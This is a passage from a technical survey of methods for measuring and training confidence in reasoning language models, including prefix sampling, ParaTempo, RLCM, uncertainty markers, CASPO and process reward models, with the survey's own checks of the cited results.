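Agreement can also be measured within a single reasoning trace. Prefix sampling cuts the trace at some point, generates several continuations, and compares the answers they reach. *Beyond the Last Answer* (2025) generates a completion from the end of every "subthought" in a trace. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) uses 16 continuations per prefix to estimate how likely the model is to reach each possible answer.

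Resampling from different points in the solution can show where disagreement arises in the three-step problem. If the model sometimes misreads the question, agreement is 0.6 before step 1 and 1.0 after it. If the error happens at step 3, agreement stays at 0.6 until that step. *Thought Branches* (2025) similarly measures how much a sentence in the reasoning affects the outcome by resampling the text that follows it.

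However, prefix sampling doesn't show whether the model committed to the right interpretation. In the example, all the continuations after the misreading at step 1 give the same wrong answer, so the jump to 1.0 shows only where the model committed. Agreement from a prefix can therefore miss self-consistent errors, just as agreement between complete samples can.

*Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) regenerates the end of each trace and checks whether the original answer comes back. Right answers return more often than wrong ones, so the check gives some information about correctness. Suppose right answers return 90% of the time and wrong ones 60%, and that half of all answers are right. An answer that returns then has a 60% chance of being right, and one that doesn't has a 20% chance. With these numbers, the check would be much better at exposing wrong answers than at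 confirming right ones.

The other difficulty is that sampling continuations throughout a trace takes a lot of compute. Sampling 16 full continuations from each of 20 evenly spaced prefixes would generate about 150 times as many tokens as the original trace contains. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) calls sampling at every step "prohibitively expensive" for long traces and tests at most 20 steps per trace. It also notes that reasoning traces have no clean boundaries between steps, so the choice of where to cut is partly arbitrary.

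Forcing a short answer at each prefix takes much less compute, but it estimates $F_t$ instead of $V_t$. Wang and colleagues use this method to create training targets, and state that it measures whether the model can answer now, not whether the full trace will succeed.

### ParaTempo

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *ParaTempo*, show that forced answers can control reasoning without any confidence training. Their system runs 16 traces, or branches, in parallel. Every 500 tokens it adds text to each branch that prompts for a final answer, reads the probabilities of up to 20 candidate answers, and then lets the reasoning continue. It averages these probabilities over the last seven checks. If $g(a)$ is the average probability of answer $a$, the branch's confidence is

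$$C = \exp\Bigl(\sum_a g(a)\log g(a)\Bigr)$$

This value is 1 if all the probability is on one answer, 0.72 for a 90–10 split between two, and 0.5 for an even split. It measures how far a branch has settled on an answer, not how likely that answer is to be right.

After a warm-up period, the system replaces low-confidence branches with copies of promising ones. It also ends a branch early, keeping its vote, once the leading answer has had at least 90% of the probability for nine checks in a row. All reasoning stops when one answer has enough support across the branches.

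Zhang and colleagues compared this with ordinary majority voting over 16 complete traces, on three sets of competition maths problems and GPQA Diamond. The table gives averages over the four tests.

| Model | Accuracy, voting → ParaTempo | Change in tokens | Change in running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 72.2% → 71.1% | −30.3% | −21.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 71.8% → 68.0% | −18.1% | −32.2% |

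The savings came with a small loss of accuracy for Qwen and a larger one for GPT-OSS. They are also relative to a method that uses many tokens. With Qwen, ParaTempo still used about 13 times as many tokens as a single trace, which was right 65.3% of the time.

A preliminary study by the same researchers compared how well several signals, measured at each check, predicted whether a branch's leading answer would stay the same over the next five checks. The entropy of recent tokens had an AUROC of 0.58, while confidence from a single forced answer had 0.71. Intermediate answers therefore predict whether a branch has settled better than token probabilities do. But a branch that keeps a wrong answer counts as stable, so these figures don't show how well either signal detects errors.

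### What confidence looks like within a trace

Zhao (2026), in *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability*, tested whether a signal measured partway through a solution predicts if the final answer is correct. After each step, Zhao sampled five completions and calculated the entropy of their answers. A solution counted as monotone if this entropy never rose by more than a tiny tolerance from one step to the next.

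With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 300 GSM8K problems, monotone solutions were right 68.8% of the time and the others 46.8%. The total drop in entropy from start to finish barely correlated with correctness, possibly because a model can become certain of a wrong answer as quickly as a right one. The gap in accuracy between monotone and other solutions was 11.5 percentage points on the full GSM8K test and 33.3 on MATH-500. In a check with three random seeds, the gap averaged only 9.1 points.

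Monotone entropy is a weak signal for any single solution. In the 300-problem test, 69 of the 221 monotone solutions were wrong, and 37 of the other 79 were right. (The paper gives 42 instead of 37, which doesn't match the 46.8% accuracy it reports for that group.) Treated as a yes-or-no confidence score, monotonicity has an AUROC of about 0.59. A controller can detect a rise in entropy as soon as it happens, but it can't confirm that a solution is monotone until the end.

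Zhao also reports that confidence based on token probabilities becomes worse calibrated as reasoning proceeds, with ECE rising from 0.186 at the first step to 0.312 at the eighth. The evidence is thin. Confidence at the first step only ranged from 0.802 to 0.818, so the ECE there is little more than the difference between 0.81 and the overall accuracy of 63%. Only longer solutions have an eighth step, and they may belong to harder problems. The paper describes the rise as steady across all eight steps but reports a rank correlation of 0.27, when a steady rise would give 1.

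More fundamentally, Zhao had no labels for whether each step was right, so the study could compare confidence at a step only with the correctness of the final answer. As Zhao acknowledges, the ECE curves describe predictions of eventual success and don't directly measure whether individual steps are correct. In the repaired trace for 17 × 24, this measure would count low confidence in the wrong step as an error, because the model eventually got the right answer.

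*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that handles images and text, on visual maths problems from the MathVista benchmark. At each point in a trace, the experiment measured the probability the model assigned to its eventual answer. Some increase is expected, since the experiment tracks whichever answer the model ends up giving. But the probability rose at a similar rate whether the answer was right or wrong, so growing confidence was no evidence of correctness.

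### How weak the control is

In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether training that rewards only final answers leaves a useful signal during reasoning. They compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with three further-trained versions. One was trained to imitate correct reasoning traces, one through reinforcement learning that rewarded only correctness, and one through on-policy distillation, in which a stronger model gave token-by-token guidance on the model's own attempts. They measured confidence by how strongly the model's next-token probabilities favoured a few options.

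Before reasoning, the researchers tested whether confidence identified the problems a model could solve. During reasoning, they stopped low-confidence traces early to use fewer tokens. After reasoning, they compared an ordinary majority vote with a vote among the most confident 10% of traces. The figures before and after reasoning are averages over four maths benchmarks.

| Training | Before: AUROC | During: AIME 2024 accuracy, full → 30% of tokens | After: accuracy, all traces → most confident 10% |
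|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.59 | – | 46.2% → 46.4% |
| Imitation of correct traces | 0.53 | 18.8% → 26.9% | 59.8% → 54.4% |
| Correctness-only reinforcement learning | 0.32 | 21.6% → 22.9% | 57.4% → 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.64 | 20.8% → 26.5% | 58.5% → 53.5% |

After correctness-only training, the model's confidence before reasoning tended to be higher on harder problems. Confidence became useful once the model had committed to an approach, and was most useful after the trace was complete. It still helped with early stopping. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose to 25.1% with half the tokens, though most of this gain disappeared with 30% of the tokens.

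Li and colleagues improved the results by using confidence only from the parts of a trace where it was reliable. Those parts differ between models, so a controller would have to find them separately for each model. They are also defined relative to the length of the finished trace, which isn't known while the model is still writing.

These results justify calling the control weak, especially for revising. Neither a final reward nor agreement between finished answers identifies the faulty step, and none of these experiments shows that an intermediate signal trained only through the final answer does so reliably. The signals are measurably useful for deciding when to stop, but how useful depends on the model and the point in the trace. They do give some control. Training on correctness alone left a signal that improved early stopping, final confidence worked as a retrieval trigger, and sampling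 from prefixes can turn a final-answer signal into an intermediate one, though this uses extra tokens.

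## Training confidence at intermediate steps

If a reward for final confidence does not constrain confidence at intermediate steps, a trainer can score confidence at those steps directly. Each scored step needs a target, and methods differ in the target they use. Some use whether the model could answer correctly at that point, others whether it will eventually succeed, and others whether the current step is correct. The two papers that criticised final-answer signals each proposed its own method.

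### Rewarding a gap in confidence

Wang and colleagues call their method RLCM (reinforcement learning with confidence margin). They first tried a Brier penalty on final confidence and found that changing its weight mostly traded accuracy against calibration. RLCM instead rewards the model when confidence is higher at good points in a trace than at bad ones. For each trace sampled in training, it works as follows:

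1. Cut the trace at several preset lengths, which gives several prefixes.
2. At each cut, close the reasoning and add a sentence that asks for the final answer immediately. Sample four short answers and record the share that are right, $Y_b$.
3. Feed the model's final-layer activations at the cut to a probe, a small two-layer network that outputs a confidence $C_b$ between 0 and 1.
4. Call a prefix good if $Y_b$ is at least 0.5 and bad otherwise.
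5. Subtract the average confidence of the bad prefixes from that of the good ones.

The result is the margin:

$$R_{\text{margin}} = \text{mean}(C_b \text{ over good prefixes}) - \text{mean}(C_b \text{ over bad prefixes})$$

The full reward is $R_{\text{ans}} + \lambda R_{\text{margin}}$, where $R_{\text{ans}}$ is 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one. The experiments used $\lambda = 0.1$, so the reward depends mostly on whether the final answer is correct.

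Suppose forced answers succeed at rates of 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.0 at four cuts, and the probe's confidence is 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The probe's average confidence is 0.4 on the two bad prefixes and 0.8 on the two good ones, so the margin is 0.4. If the final answer is right, the total reward is 1.04.

Four forced answers give a noisy label. A prefix with a true success rate of 0.4 produces at least two right answers out of four 52% of the time, so RLCM labels it good slightly more often than bad.

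### What the probe's own loss adds

A large margin doesn't imply calibrated confidence. The table keeps the success rates from the example but changes the confidence. The last column is the mean squared distance between confidence and success rate.

| Confidence at the four cuts | Margin | Squared distance from success rates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.01 |
| 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.02 |
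| 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 1.0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1.0 | 0.06 |

Raising every value by 0.1 leaves the margin unchanged, and the margin is largest when every value expresses complete certainty. Training the probe with the margin reward would therefore make its values too extreme.

Wang and colleagues avoid this by giving the probe a separate loss, summed over all the cuts:

$$-\bigl[\,Y_b \log C_b + (1 - Y_b)\log(1 - C_b)\,\bigr]$$

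This loss is the logarithmic score with a success rate in place of a single mark. It is lowest at $C_b = Y_b$, so it trains the probe to predict the success rates. The loss updates only the probe, and the margin reward updates only the language model. The model therefore gets a higher reward for writing traces in which the probe can distinguish good prefixes from bad ones. The two train together because the probe must adapt as the model changes to stay calibrated.

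The margin also has the side effect of favouring traces that reach an answerable state before the first cut. If a trace has no bad prefixes, the average confidence for bad prefixes counts as zero, so a trace with an average confidence of 0.8 on its good prefixes gets a margin of 0.8, twice that of the trace in the example. This might encourage a model to settle on an answer early, but the experiments don't isolate this effect.

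### Results on a 7-billion-parameter model

The experiments start from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. All the reinforcement learning used maths problems. The first five tests in the table are maths, LiveCodeBench tests programming, and LogiQA tests logical reasoning.

| Test | Accuracy: correctness-only | Accuracy: RLCR | Accuracy: RLCM | ECE: before | ECE: correctness-only | ECE: RLCR | ECE: RLCM |
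|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 89.1% | 88.8% | 89.1% | 0.132 | 0.203 | 0.065 | 0.133 |
| AIME 2024 | 47.9% | 47.3% | 49.2% | 0.095 | 0.108 | 0.243 | 0.061 |
| AIME 2025 | 37.3% | 35.8% | 36.0% | 0.155 | 0.195 | 0.321 | 0.123 |
| AMC | 79.8% | 76.4% | 78.5% | 0.067 | 0.045 | 0.111 | 0.070 |
| OlympiadBench | 56.6% | 56.8% | 56.0% | 0.059 | 0.096 | 0.205 | 0.068 |
| LiveCodeBench | 38.0% | 36.1% | 38.9% | 0.182 | 0.130 | 0.218 | 0.051 |
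| LogiQA | 49.0% | 49.5% | 49.7% | 0.336 | 0.154 | 0.404 | 0.145 |
| GPQA | 36.0% | 17.3% | 37.1% | 0.263 | 0.054 | 0.517 | 0.044 |

RLCM has the lowest ECE on five of the eight tests, including both years of AIME, and its accuracy stays close to that of correctness-only training. On MATH-500, RLCR's ECE is half RLCM's. All of RLCM's calibration error there is underconfidence. It was right 89% of the time, with an average confidence of about 76%.

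On the five maths tests, RLCM improved calibration only slightly over the starting model. Average ECE was 0.101 before reinforcement learning, 0.130 after correctness-only training and 0.091 after RLCM. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 61.8% with RLCM, so its main benefit on maths was higher accuracy without the loss of calibration that correctness-only training caused. Its gains over the starting model were much larger on the three other tests.

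Two of the comparisons also favour RLCM for reasons other than its reward. The starting model and the correctness-only model had no probe, so Wang and colleagues trained one for each afterwards, using traces from just 80 problems, whereas RLCM's probe was trained throughout reinforcement learning. RLCR's GPQA result is hard to interpret because its accuracy was below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, which suggests that something other than a lack of knowledge lowered its score.

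The margin rewards separating good states from bad, but the results tables do not include AUROC, which would measure that separation. Weighting votes by confidence gives some indirect evidence. It raised RLCM's accuracy to 74.8%, from 73.3% with a plain majority vote. The gain for correctness-only training was smaller, from 71.9% to 72.3%. For RLCR, weighting lowered accuracy from 68.3% to 67.5%, although it helped in the experiments of Damani and colleagues.

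### Separating placement, reward and readout

RLCM differs from RLCR in where it applies the confidence reward, the form of that reward, and how it measures confidence. An ablation separates the effects of the first two differences. Every version in the ablation trains a probe along with the model and gives the confidence reward the same weight.

| Confidence reward | AIME 2024 accuracy | AIME 2024 ECE | AIME 2025 ECE | OlympiadBench ECE |
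|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score, final answer only | 49.6% | 0.224 | 0.317 | 0.200 |
| Margin, final answer only | 45.6% | 0.122 | 0.201 | 0.126 |
| Brier score, intermediate points | 49.3% | 0.064 | 0.171 | 0.100 |
| Margin, intermediate points (RLCM) | 49.2% | 0.061 | 0.123 | 0.068 |

Placement has the larger effect with the Brier score. Moving that reward to intermediate points cut ECE on AIME 2024 from 0.224 to 0.064. Replacing the Brier score with the margin at those points lowered ECE by only another 0.003, a difference too small to be meaningful on a 30-problem exam. On the other two tests, the same replacement lowered ECE by 0.048 and 0.032.

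The final-answer margin rewards confidence in right answers but doesn't penalize confidence in wrong ones, whereas RLCM's intermediate margin subtracts confidence at bad prefixes. The missing penalty may explain some of the difference between those two rows.

A direct comparison of RLCM and RLCR can't separate the effect of training from the effect of how confidence is read out, because RLCM's confidence comes from a probe and RLCR's is a number the model writes. Wang and colleagues argue that written numbers are too coarse. Their plot of RLCR's confidence has a mean of 0.23, with most values near zero. But it can't show RLCR's confidence on the eight tests above, where the average was at least 0.58 on every test. That average equals accuracy plus ECE, because RLCR's calibration error on each test was all overconfidence.

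The ablation gives better evidence on this question. The version with a final-answer Brier score has nearly the same reward as RLCR but reads confidence from a probe. Its ECE was 0.224, 0.317 and 0.200 on the three tests, compared with 0.243, 0.321 and 0.205 for RLCR. The probe alone therefore doesn't seem to explain much of RLCM's lead. But the two methods differ in more than the readout, since RLCR also trains the model to write its confidence as a number. Attaching a probe to a model trained with RLCR would test the readout's effect more directly. Oddly, the final-answer Brier reward did worse than correctness-only training with a probe added later, which had an ECE of 0.108 on AIME 2024. Wang and colleagues note that the error is overconfidence but don't explain its source.

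Readout can still matter in other settings. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) points out that sampling a number blocks the direct gradient from a calibration loss, so the loss has to act through a single reward for the whole response. Its method, CREDO, uses a readout the gradient can pass through. The paper reports that CREDO has better accuracy and calibration than the baselines in both maths and code.

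### Stopping early with RLCM

Wang and colleagues used the probe to decide when the model should stop reasoning on AMC problems. Their controller stopped and answered if confidence rose above an upper threshold, and gave up on the problem if confidence stayed below a lower one.

Learn-Then-Test, a statistical procedure, sets the thresholds using problems with known answers. The user chooses an acceptable error rate and a probability with which the limit must hold, and the procedure tests candidate thresholds and keeps those that pass. The guarantee doesn't require calibrated confidence, but with a poor signal the procedure has to choose cautious thresholds, and the model uses more tokens than it needs.

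All three methods kept within the error limit. RLCM's accuracy followed the requested accuracy most closely. Correctness-only training was more accurate than requested, and it used substantially more tokens than RLCM at similar targets. RLCR's accuracy changed in steps, because a threshold can't separate answers with the same written confidence. Wang and colleagues plot these results for one benchmark but don't give a number for the tokens saved.

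RLCM also had the lowest average ECE across the five maths tests at almost every trace length measured. This measurement again uses forced answers, so it shows that the probe predicts whether the model can answer now. That is enough for the upper threshold, but the lower one requires a forecast of eventual success. Waiting for persistently low confidence reduces the risk of giving up too soon, but a long problem can remain unanswerable until near the end.

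### Training a model to mark its doubts

Guo and colleagues put the signal into the text. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write the word "uncertain" in angle brackets whenever it is unsure of a fact. After supervised training on example traces, the model trained with reinforcement learning on about 11,000 trivia-style questions. The reward was:

| | No marker | Marker |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 5 | 3.5 |
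| Wrong answer | −2 | 0 |

A response also loses 0.5 for each marker after the second, up to a total of 2.

If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is $3.5p$ with a marker and $5p - 2(1-p) = 7p - 2$ without one. Writing the marker pays when

$$3.5p > 7p - 2, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p < \tfrac{4}{7} \approx 0.57$$

The marker is therefore a one-bit confidence statement, meaning "less than 57% likely to be right". It doesn't encourage deliberate errors, because a right answer always earns more reward than a wrong one.

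The trained model's behaviour fits this threshold on average. On 1,100 held-out questions, its answers were right 33% of the time with a marker and 66% without one. For a Qwen2.5-7B model with the same training, the figures were 24% and 64%. An earlier version of the reward used the values 5, 1, 0 and −1, which put the threshold at 0.2. The model trained with it wrote the marker in 40.0% of responses, compared with 57.5% for the model trained with the later version. It was more accurate, at 48.7% against 46.6%, but it marked only 61% of its wrong answers, compared with 76%.

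### The marker's position

The reward depends on whether the marker appears, not on where. A marker beside the doubtful claim earns the same as one written just before the answer. The model could even gain by waiting. Suppose an answer starts with a 50% chance of being right, and by the end of the reasoning that chance has become either 90% or 10%, with equal probability. If the model decides at the start, its best choice is to write the marker, which earns 1.75 on average. If it decides at the end, it can omit the marker in the first case and write it in the second, earning

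$$\tfrac{1}{2}(7 \times 0.9 - 2) + \tfrac{1}{2}(3.5 \times 0.1) = 2.325$$

The position of the first marker varied widely across responses rather than falling mostly near the end. Guo and colleagues take this as confirmation that training produced a signal during reasoning. But the variation may come from the supervised examples, which already contained such signals within the reasoning. It also doesn't show that the markers fall on the risky steps, and the study has no labels for individual steps.

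The paper's examples show the marker placed both well and badly. When asked where the founder of the National Women's Party was born, the model identified Alice Paul, wrote that it couldn't find her birthplace, and put the marker right after that. When asked when England last won the World Cup, it gave the right year, then put the marker beside a confused remark about whether England had won since. A controller that revised the marked step would help in the first case but waste effort in the second.

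### How many wrong answers the marker catches

Across six factual datasets, average accuracy rose from 17.7% before training to 28.5% after training. Most of this increase may come from better formatting. The scoring uses the final answer line, which the untrained model included in 58.9% of its responses, compared with 99.9% after training. If every answer scored as correct had that line, about 30% of the untrained model's responses with the line were correct, slightly more than after training. The responses without it may have been to harder questions, but the accuracy figures alone don't show that training improved the model's reasoning.

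Guo and colleagues give two figures for how many failures the marker exposes, 58.7% and 88.2%. They have different denominators and come from different tests:

- The 58.7% comes from the six datasets. The text describes it as a share of wrong answers, but it must be a share of all responses, because it adds up with the 10.2% that were right and marked to the overall marker rate of 68.9%. Since 71.5% of responses were wrong, the marker appeared in about 82% of wrong answers.
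- The 88.2% is a share of wrong answers on held-out development questions. It describes a two-stage system, in which a probe reads the model's activations around the first marker and decides whether to retrieve a document. According to the paper, this system sent 576 of 653 wrong answers to retrieval.

The second figure conflicts with other counts in the paper. Of the 649 development responses with a marker, 76.9% were wrong, or about 499. A system that retrieves only after a marker therefore can't send 576 wrong answers to retrieval, so its coverage could be at most 499 out of 653, or 76%. The best probe caught about 87% of the wrong answers among the marked responses, which would lower coverage to about 66%.

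Trigger precision, the share of retrievals that follow a wrong answer, rose from 53.5% before training to 83.2% after. Retrieving after every marker would give a precision of 76.9%, so the probe adds about 6 percentage points.

A probe can detect a model's failures without marker training. In a separate comparison, a probe on the untrained Llama caught 86% of its wrong answers with 89% precision, although high precision was easier to reach there because 73% of that model's answers were wrong. The trained marker caught 88% of wrong answers with 80% precision, when 53% of answers were wrong. The marker adds a visible signal that software can use without access to activations, although the retrieval system above also used a probe.

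### Retrieval after a marker

In the retrieval experiment, the marker-trained model reached 40.9% exact-match accuracy. Both it and the model that stated its confidence after answering did much better than the untrained model, which scored 25.9% without retrieval and 28.4% when it always retrieved. DRAGIN, an existing method that decides during generation when to retrieve, scored 32.7%, although it retrieved on 76.8% of questions, more often than either trained model.

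Selective retrieval clearly helps on some datasets. Always retrieving lowered the untrained model's accuracy on TriviaQA from 54.8% to 43.0%, presumably because the documents misled it on questions it could already answer. The marker-trained model retrieved on 34.0% of TriviaQA questions and scored 66.6%, the best result of any method on that dataset. On MuSiQue, where each question requires several facts, it retrieved 94.2% of the time, so its retrieval was hardly selective. It scored 17.6%, compared with 21.8% for the model that stated its confidence.

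These comparisons don't isolate the quality of the trigger, because Guo and colleagues' models were trained to answer factual questions in the required format and the existing retrieval methods had no such training. A fairer baseline would be the same trained model with retrieval always on, always off, or triggered at random at the same rate as the original trigger. Guo and colleagues don't report such a baseline.

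### Training on the correctness of each step

Neither RLCM nor the marker trains on whether an individual step is right. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-Aware Alignment Makes Reasoning LLMs More Reliable*, do this with a method called CASPO. A separate maths model judges each step, and the trainer measures the step's confidence by the entropy of the next-token probabilities, with low entropy meaning high confidence. The trainer then builds pairs of a preferred and a rejected step:

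- If a step is right and confident, the trainer leaves it out.
- If it is right but unconfident, it becomes the preferred step, and a likely alternative becomes the rejected one.
- If it is wrong, a correct step becomes the preferred one and the wrong step the rejected one.

Training on these pairs makes the preferred steps more probable relative to the rejected ones. This should raise confidence in steps the model can get right. But no pair teaches the model to stay uncertain when it can't know the right step, because the preferred step is always correct. The method therefore trains accuracy more directly than calibration, and its entropy score isn't a probability of being right.

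When solving problems, the system explores several branches of reasoning and multiplies the confidence of the steps in each. It drops a branch when the product falls below a threshold. The product shrinks as a branch gets longer, so ten steps at 0.95 give 0.60 and twenty give 0.36. A fixed threshold can therefore remove a long solution even if its steps have the same confidence as those in a short one.

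Training raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average accuracy on five maths tests from about 44% to about 51%, and pruning raised it to 56.1%. Majority voting on the trained model reached 53.9% with the same number of samples.

Chen and colleagues tested pruning with three models on five benchmarks outside maths. In all 15 cases, it raised accuracy by 5% of its previous value, to within 0.1 percentage points. On three of the maths tests, the relative increase was 7% for every model, again to within 0.1 points. Separate measurements rarely agree this closely, so the benefit of pruning needs independent confirmation.

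### Forecasting eventual success

Process reward models score the steps of another model's solution. Trainers often label a partial solution by sampling continuations and counting how many reach the right answer, so the score estimates the chance of eventual success. RLCM's forced answers don't provide this estimate.

*Know What You Don't Know* (2025) found that leading process reward models often overestimate the chance that a partial solution will lead to a correct answer. Overestimates that preserve the ranking of branches don't affect which one is picked as best, but they can lead to sampling too few solutions. If the estimated chance of success is 50% per attempt, five independent attempts should include at least one right answer 97% of the time. If the true chance is 20%, five attempts succeed only 67% of the time, and reaching 95% takes 14. The paper uses calibrated scores to adjust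 the number of samples for each problem.

The labels are noisy, as in RLCM. Three successes in four continuations and twelve in sixteen both give a rate of 0.75, but the standard error is about 0.22 for the first and 0.11 for the second. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) therefore trains the reward model to predict a Beta distribution, a probability distribution over success rates between 0 and 1. The mean is the score, and the concentration shows how reliable the score is. The loss is low when the distribution makes the observed number of successes likely, so the model doesn't have to match a rate estimated from a few samples.

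*Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (October 2026) combines an ensemble of reward models with a second network that learns from held-out examples. In a test with an 8-billion-parameter model for images and text, the method reduced expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.187 to 0.126. It did better than standard corrections that rescale a finished model's scores, including temperature scaling. An average error of 0.126 is still large for a controller that acts on a precise threshold.

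All three papers improve the judge model rather than the model that writes the reasoning. A controller can use the judge's scores, but it has to run both models.

### Late 2026 comparisons with RLCR

Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, train a model to write two confidence numbers, $c_r$ for its reasoning and $c_a$ for its answer. The reward starts from RLCR's and subtracts a penalty:

$$\lambda_{\text{pos}}(c_a - c_r)^2 \ \text{ if the answer is right,} \qquad \lambda_{\text{neg}}\,c_r^2 \ \text{ if it is wrong}$$

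The aim is for the model to state high confidence in an answer only when it also trusts the reasoning. But the only mark in the reward is the final answer's, and there is one reasoning number for the whole trace. The penalty also makes the reward improper. If both weights equal $\lambda$ and the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the best reports are

$$c_a = \frac{p}{1 + \lambda p(1-p)}, \qquad c_r = p\,c_a$$

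With $p = 0.6$ and $\lambda = 1$, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating 48% for the answer and 29% for the reasoning. The reward therefore favours underconfidence, which can lower ECE in a model that starts out overconfident. It also means $c_r$ isn't an estimate of whether the reasoning is right.

Lee and Lee trained a model on maths and compared it with RLCR and with Behavioral Calibration, a method that combines confidence statements made throughout the reasoning. The other tasks in the table are six sets of factual and reasoning questions.

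| Model and tests | ECE: RLCR | ECE: Behavioral Calibration | ECE: RL-ARC | AUROC: RLCR | AUROC: Behavioral Calibration | AUROC: RL-ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, other tasks | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-8B, maths | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-8B, other tasks | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.69 |

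RL-ARC had the lowest ECE in every row, and its accuracy was between 0.1 and 1.7 percentage points higher than RLCR's. In the ablation on Qwen2.5-7B's other tasks, the penalty for wrong answers alone brought ECE down to 0.15, while the penalty for right answers alone left it at 0.21. In theory, the penalty for wrong answers shouldn't change the answer confidence, because the model can avoid it by always stating 0% confidence in its reasoning. It may work because a model that states low confidence in its reasoning tends to state lower confidence in its answer too.

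Behavioral Calibration is the closest of these methods to step-level training, and it had a higher ECE and a lower AUROC than RLCR in all four rows. Lee and Lee had no stake in either method, although they did have a stake in showing that both leave room for improvement. Their result suggests that collecting confidence throughout a trace doesn't by itself improve confidence in the final answer. They didn't test whether the intermediate statements would help a controller, and they left out RLCM, so the evidence for RLCM still comes from the paper that introduced it.

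## Whether stated confidence reflects the model's internal state

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often its answers are right, and faithful if that confidence reflects its internal uncertainty, which researchers estimate from repeated samples, token probabilities or activations. A model can have either property without the other.

A model that is right on 75% of questions and states 75% confidence every time is calibrated. But if its sampled answers agree 90% of the time on half the questions and 60% of the time on the rest, the constant 75% does not reflect this internal difference. Conversely, a model that gives the same wrong name in ten out of ten samples and states 100% confidence reports its internal state accurately, but the number will mislead anyone who relies on it.

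A developer can fix the first failure by changing how the model reports the information it already has, but fixing the second requires information that the model's samples don't contain.

### Scoring faithfulness

*Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) gives the usual formula. For a response with sentences $s_1, \dots, s_L$, the score is

$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\bigl|D(s_l) - C(s_l)\bigr|$$

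where $D$ is how confident the wording sounds, from 0 to 1, and $C$ is the internal confidence. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) measures $C$ as the rate at which other sampled responses don't contradict the statement. If we use stated percentages for $D$, the model that always states 75% scores 0.85, and the one that is sure of the wrong name scores 1.

A model whose samples nearly always agree could score well by always sounding certain. To prevent this, researchers use cMFG, which groups responses by internal confidence and weights every level equally. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* describes 0.5 as the score when wording and confidence are unrelated. A model that always sounds certain does score 0.5 if its internal confidence spans the whole range, but one that always states 50% would score 0.75, because its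 stated and internal confidence differ by only 0.25 on average. A score below about 0.75 is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness. Later papers use a variant, cMFG\*, which covers only the range of internal confidence the model shows. On a narrower range, always stating the midpoint scores even higher.

### Information about correctness in the activations

A model could report its chance of being right only if it had some information about that chance. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for this information in six open reasoning models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They split each reasoning trace wherever a word such as "wait" or "alternatively" signalled a new attempt, then merged the pieces until each passage contained an intermediate answer. Gemini 2.0 Flash marked each answer right or wrong against the known solution. The researchers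 then used a small probe to predict these marks from the model's final-layer activations at the end of each passage.

The probes worked well on the kind of problem they were trained on, with an ECE between 0.01 and 0.14 across three maths datasets and KnowLogic, a set of logic questions. The table shows AUROC and ECE for R1-Distill-Llama-8B when the training and test problems differ.

| Probe trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
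|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82, 0.05 | 0.80, 0.08 | 0.69, 0.25 | 0.56, 0.10 |
| MATH | 0.83, 0.04 | 0.84, 0.03 | 0.76, 0.28 | 0.63, 0.08 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77, 0.17 | 0.74, 0.19 | 0.81, 0.31 | 0.67, 0.07 |

A probe trained on AIME had an AUROC of 0.80 and an ECE of 0.10 on AIME answers. The probe trained on logic ranked those answers just as well, but its ECE was three times as large. Ranking transfers better than calibration, but even ranking fails to transfer from grade-school maths to logic.

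The signal appears before the model gives its answer. On MATH, a probe's accuracy was already about 65% a tenth of the way through the passage leading to an answer, and it peaked at 79%. Zhang and colleagues also found a weaker signal in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has no reasoning training.

They argue that reasoning models don't make full use of this information. When they ended R1-Distill-Llama-8B's reasoning at the first intermediate answer with a probe score above 0.85, accuracy on MATH fell from 88.6% to 88.2% and token use fell by 24%. At one token budget, stopping with the probe gave 87.4% accuracy, compared with about 82.5% for stopping after a fixed number of intermediate answers. So the model often kept reasoning after its activations already indicated a right answer. But a probe that only recognised easy problems would save tokens too, so the experiment doesn't show how well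 the probe separates right from wrong answers within one trace.

A successful probe does not show that the model believes what the probe predicts. The probe learns which internal features correlate with correctness by training on answers known to be right or wrong, but the model may never use those features when it states its confidence.

### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

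Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, examined how signals of accuracy and stated confidence relate inside three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used three prompts, which asked for only an answer, only a confidence, or both. A linear probe on the activations from the answer-only prompt predicted how often the model would be right over 50 samples. Another linear probe, on the activations from the confidence-only prompt, predicted the confidence the model would state.

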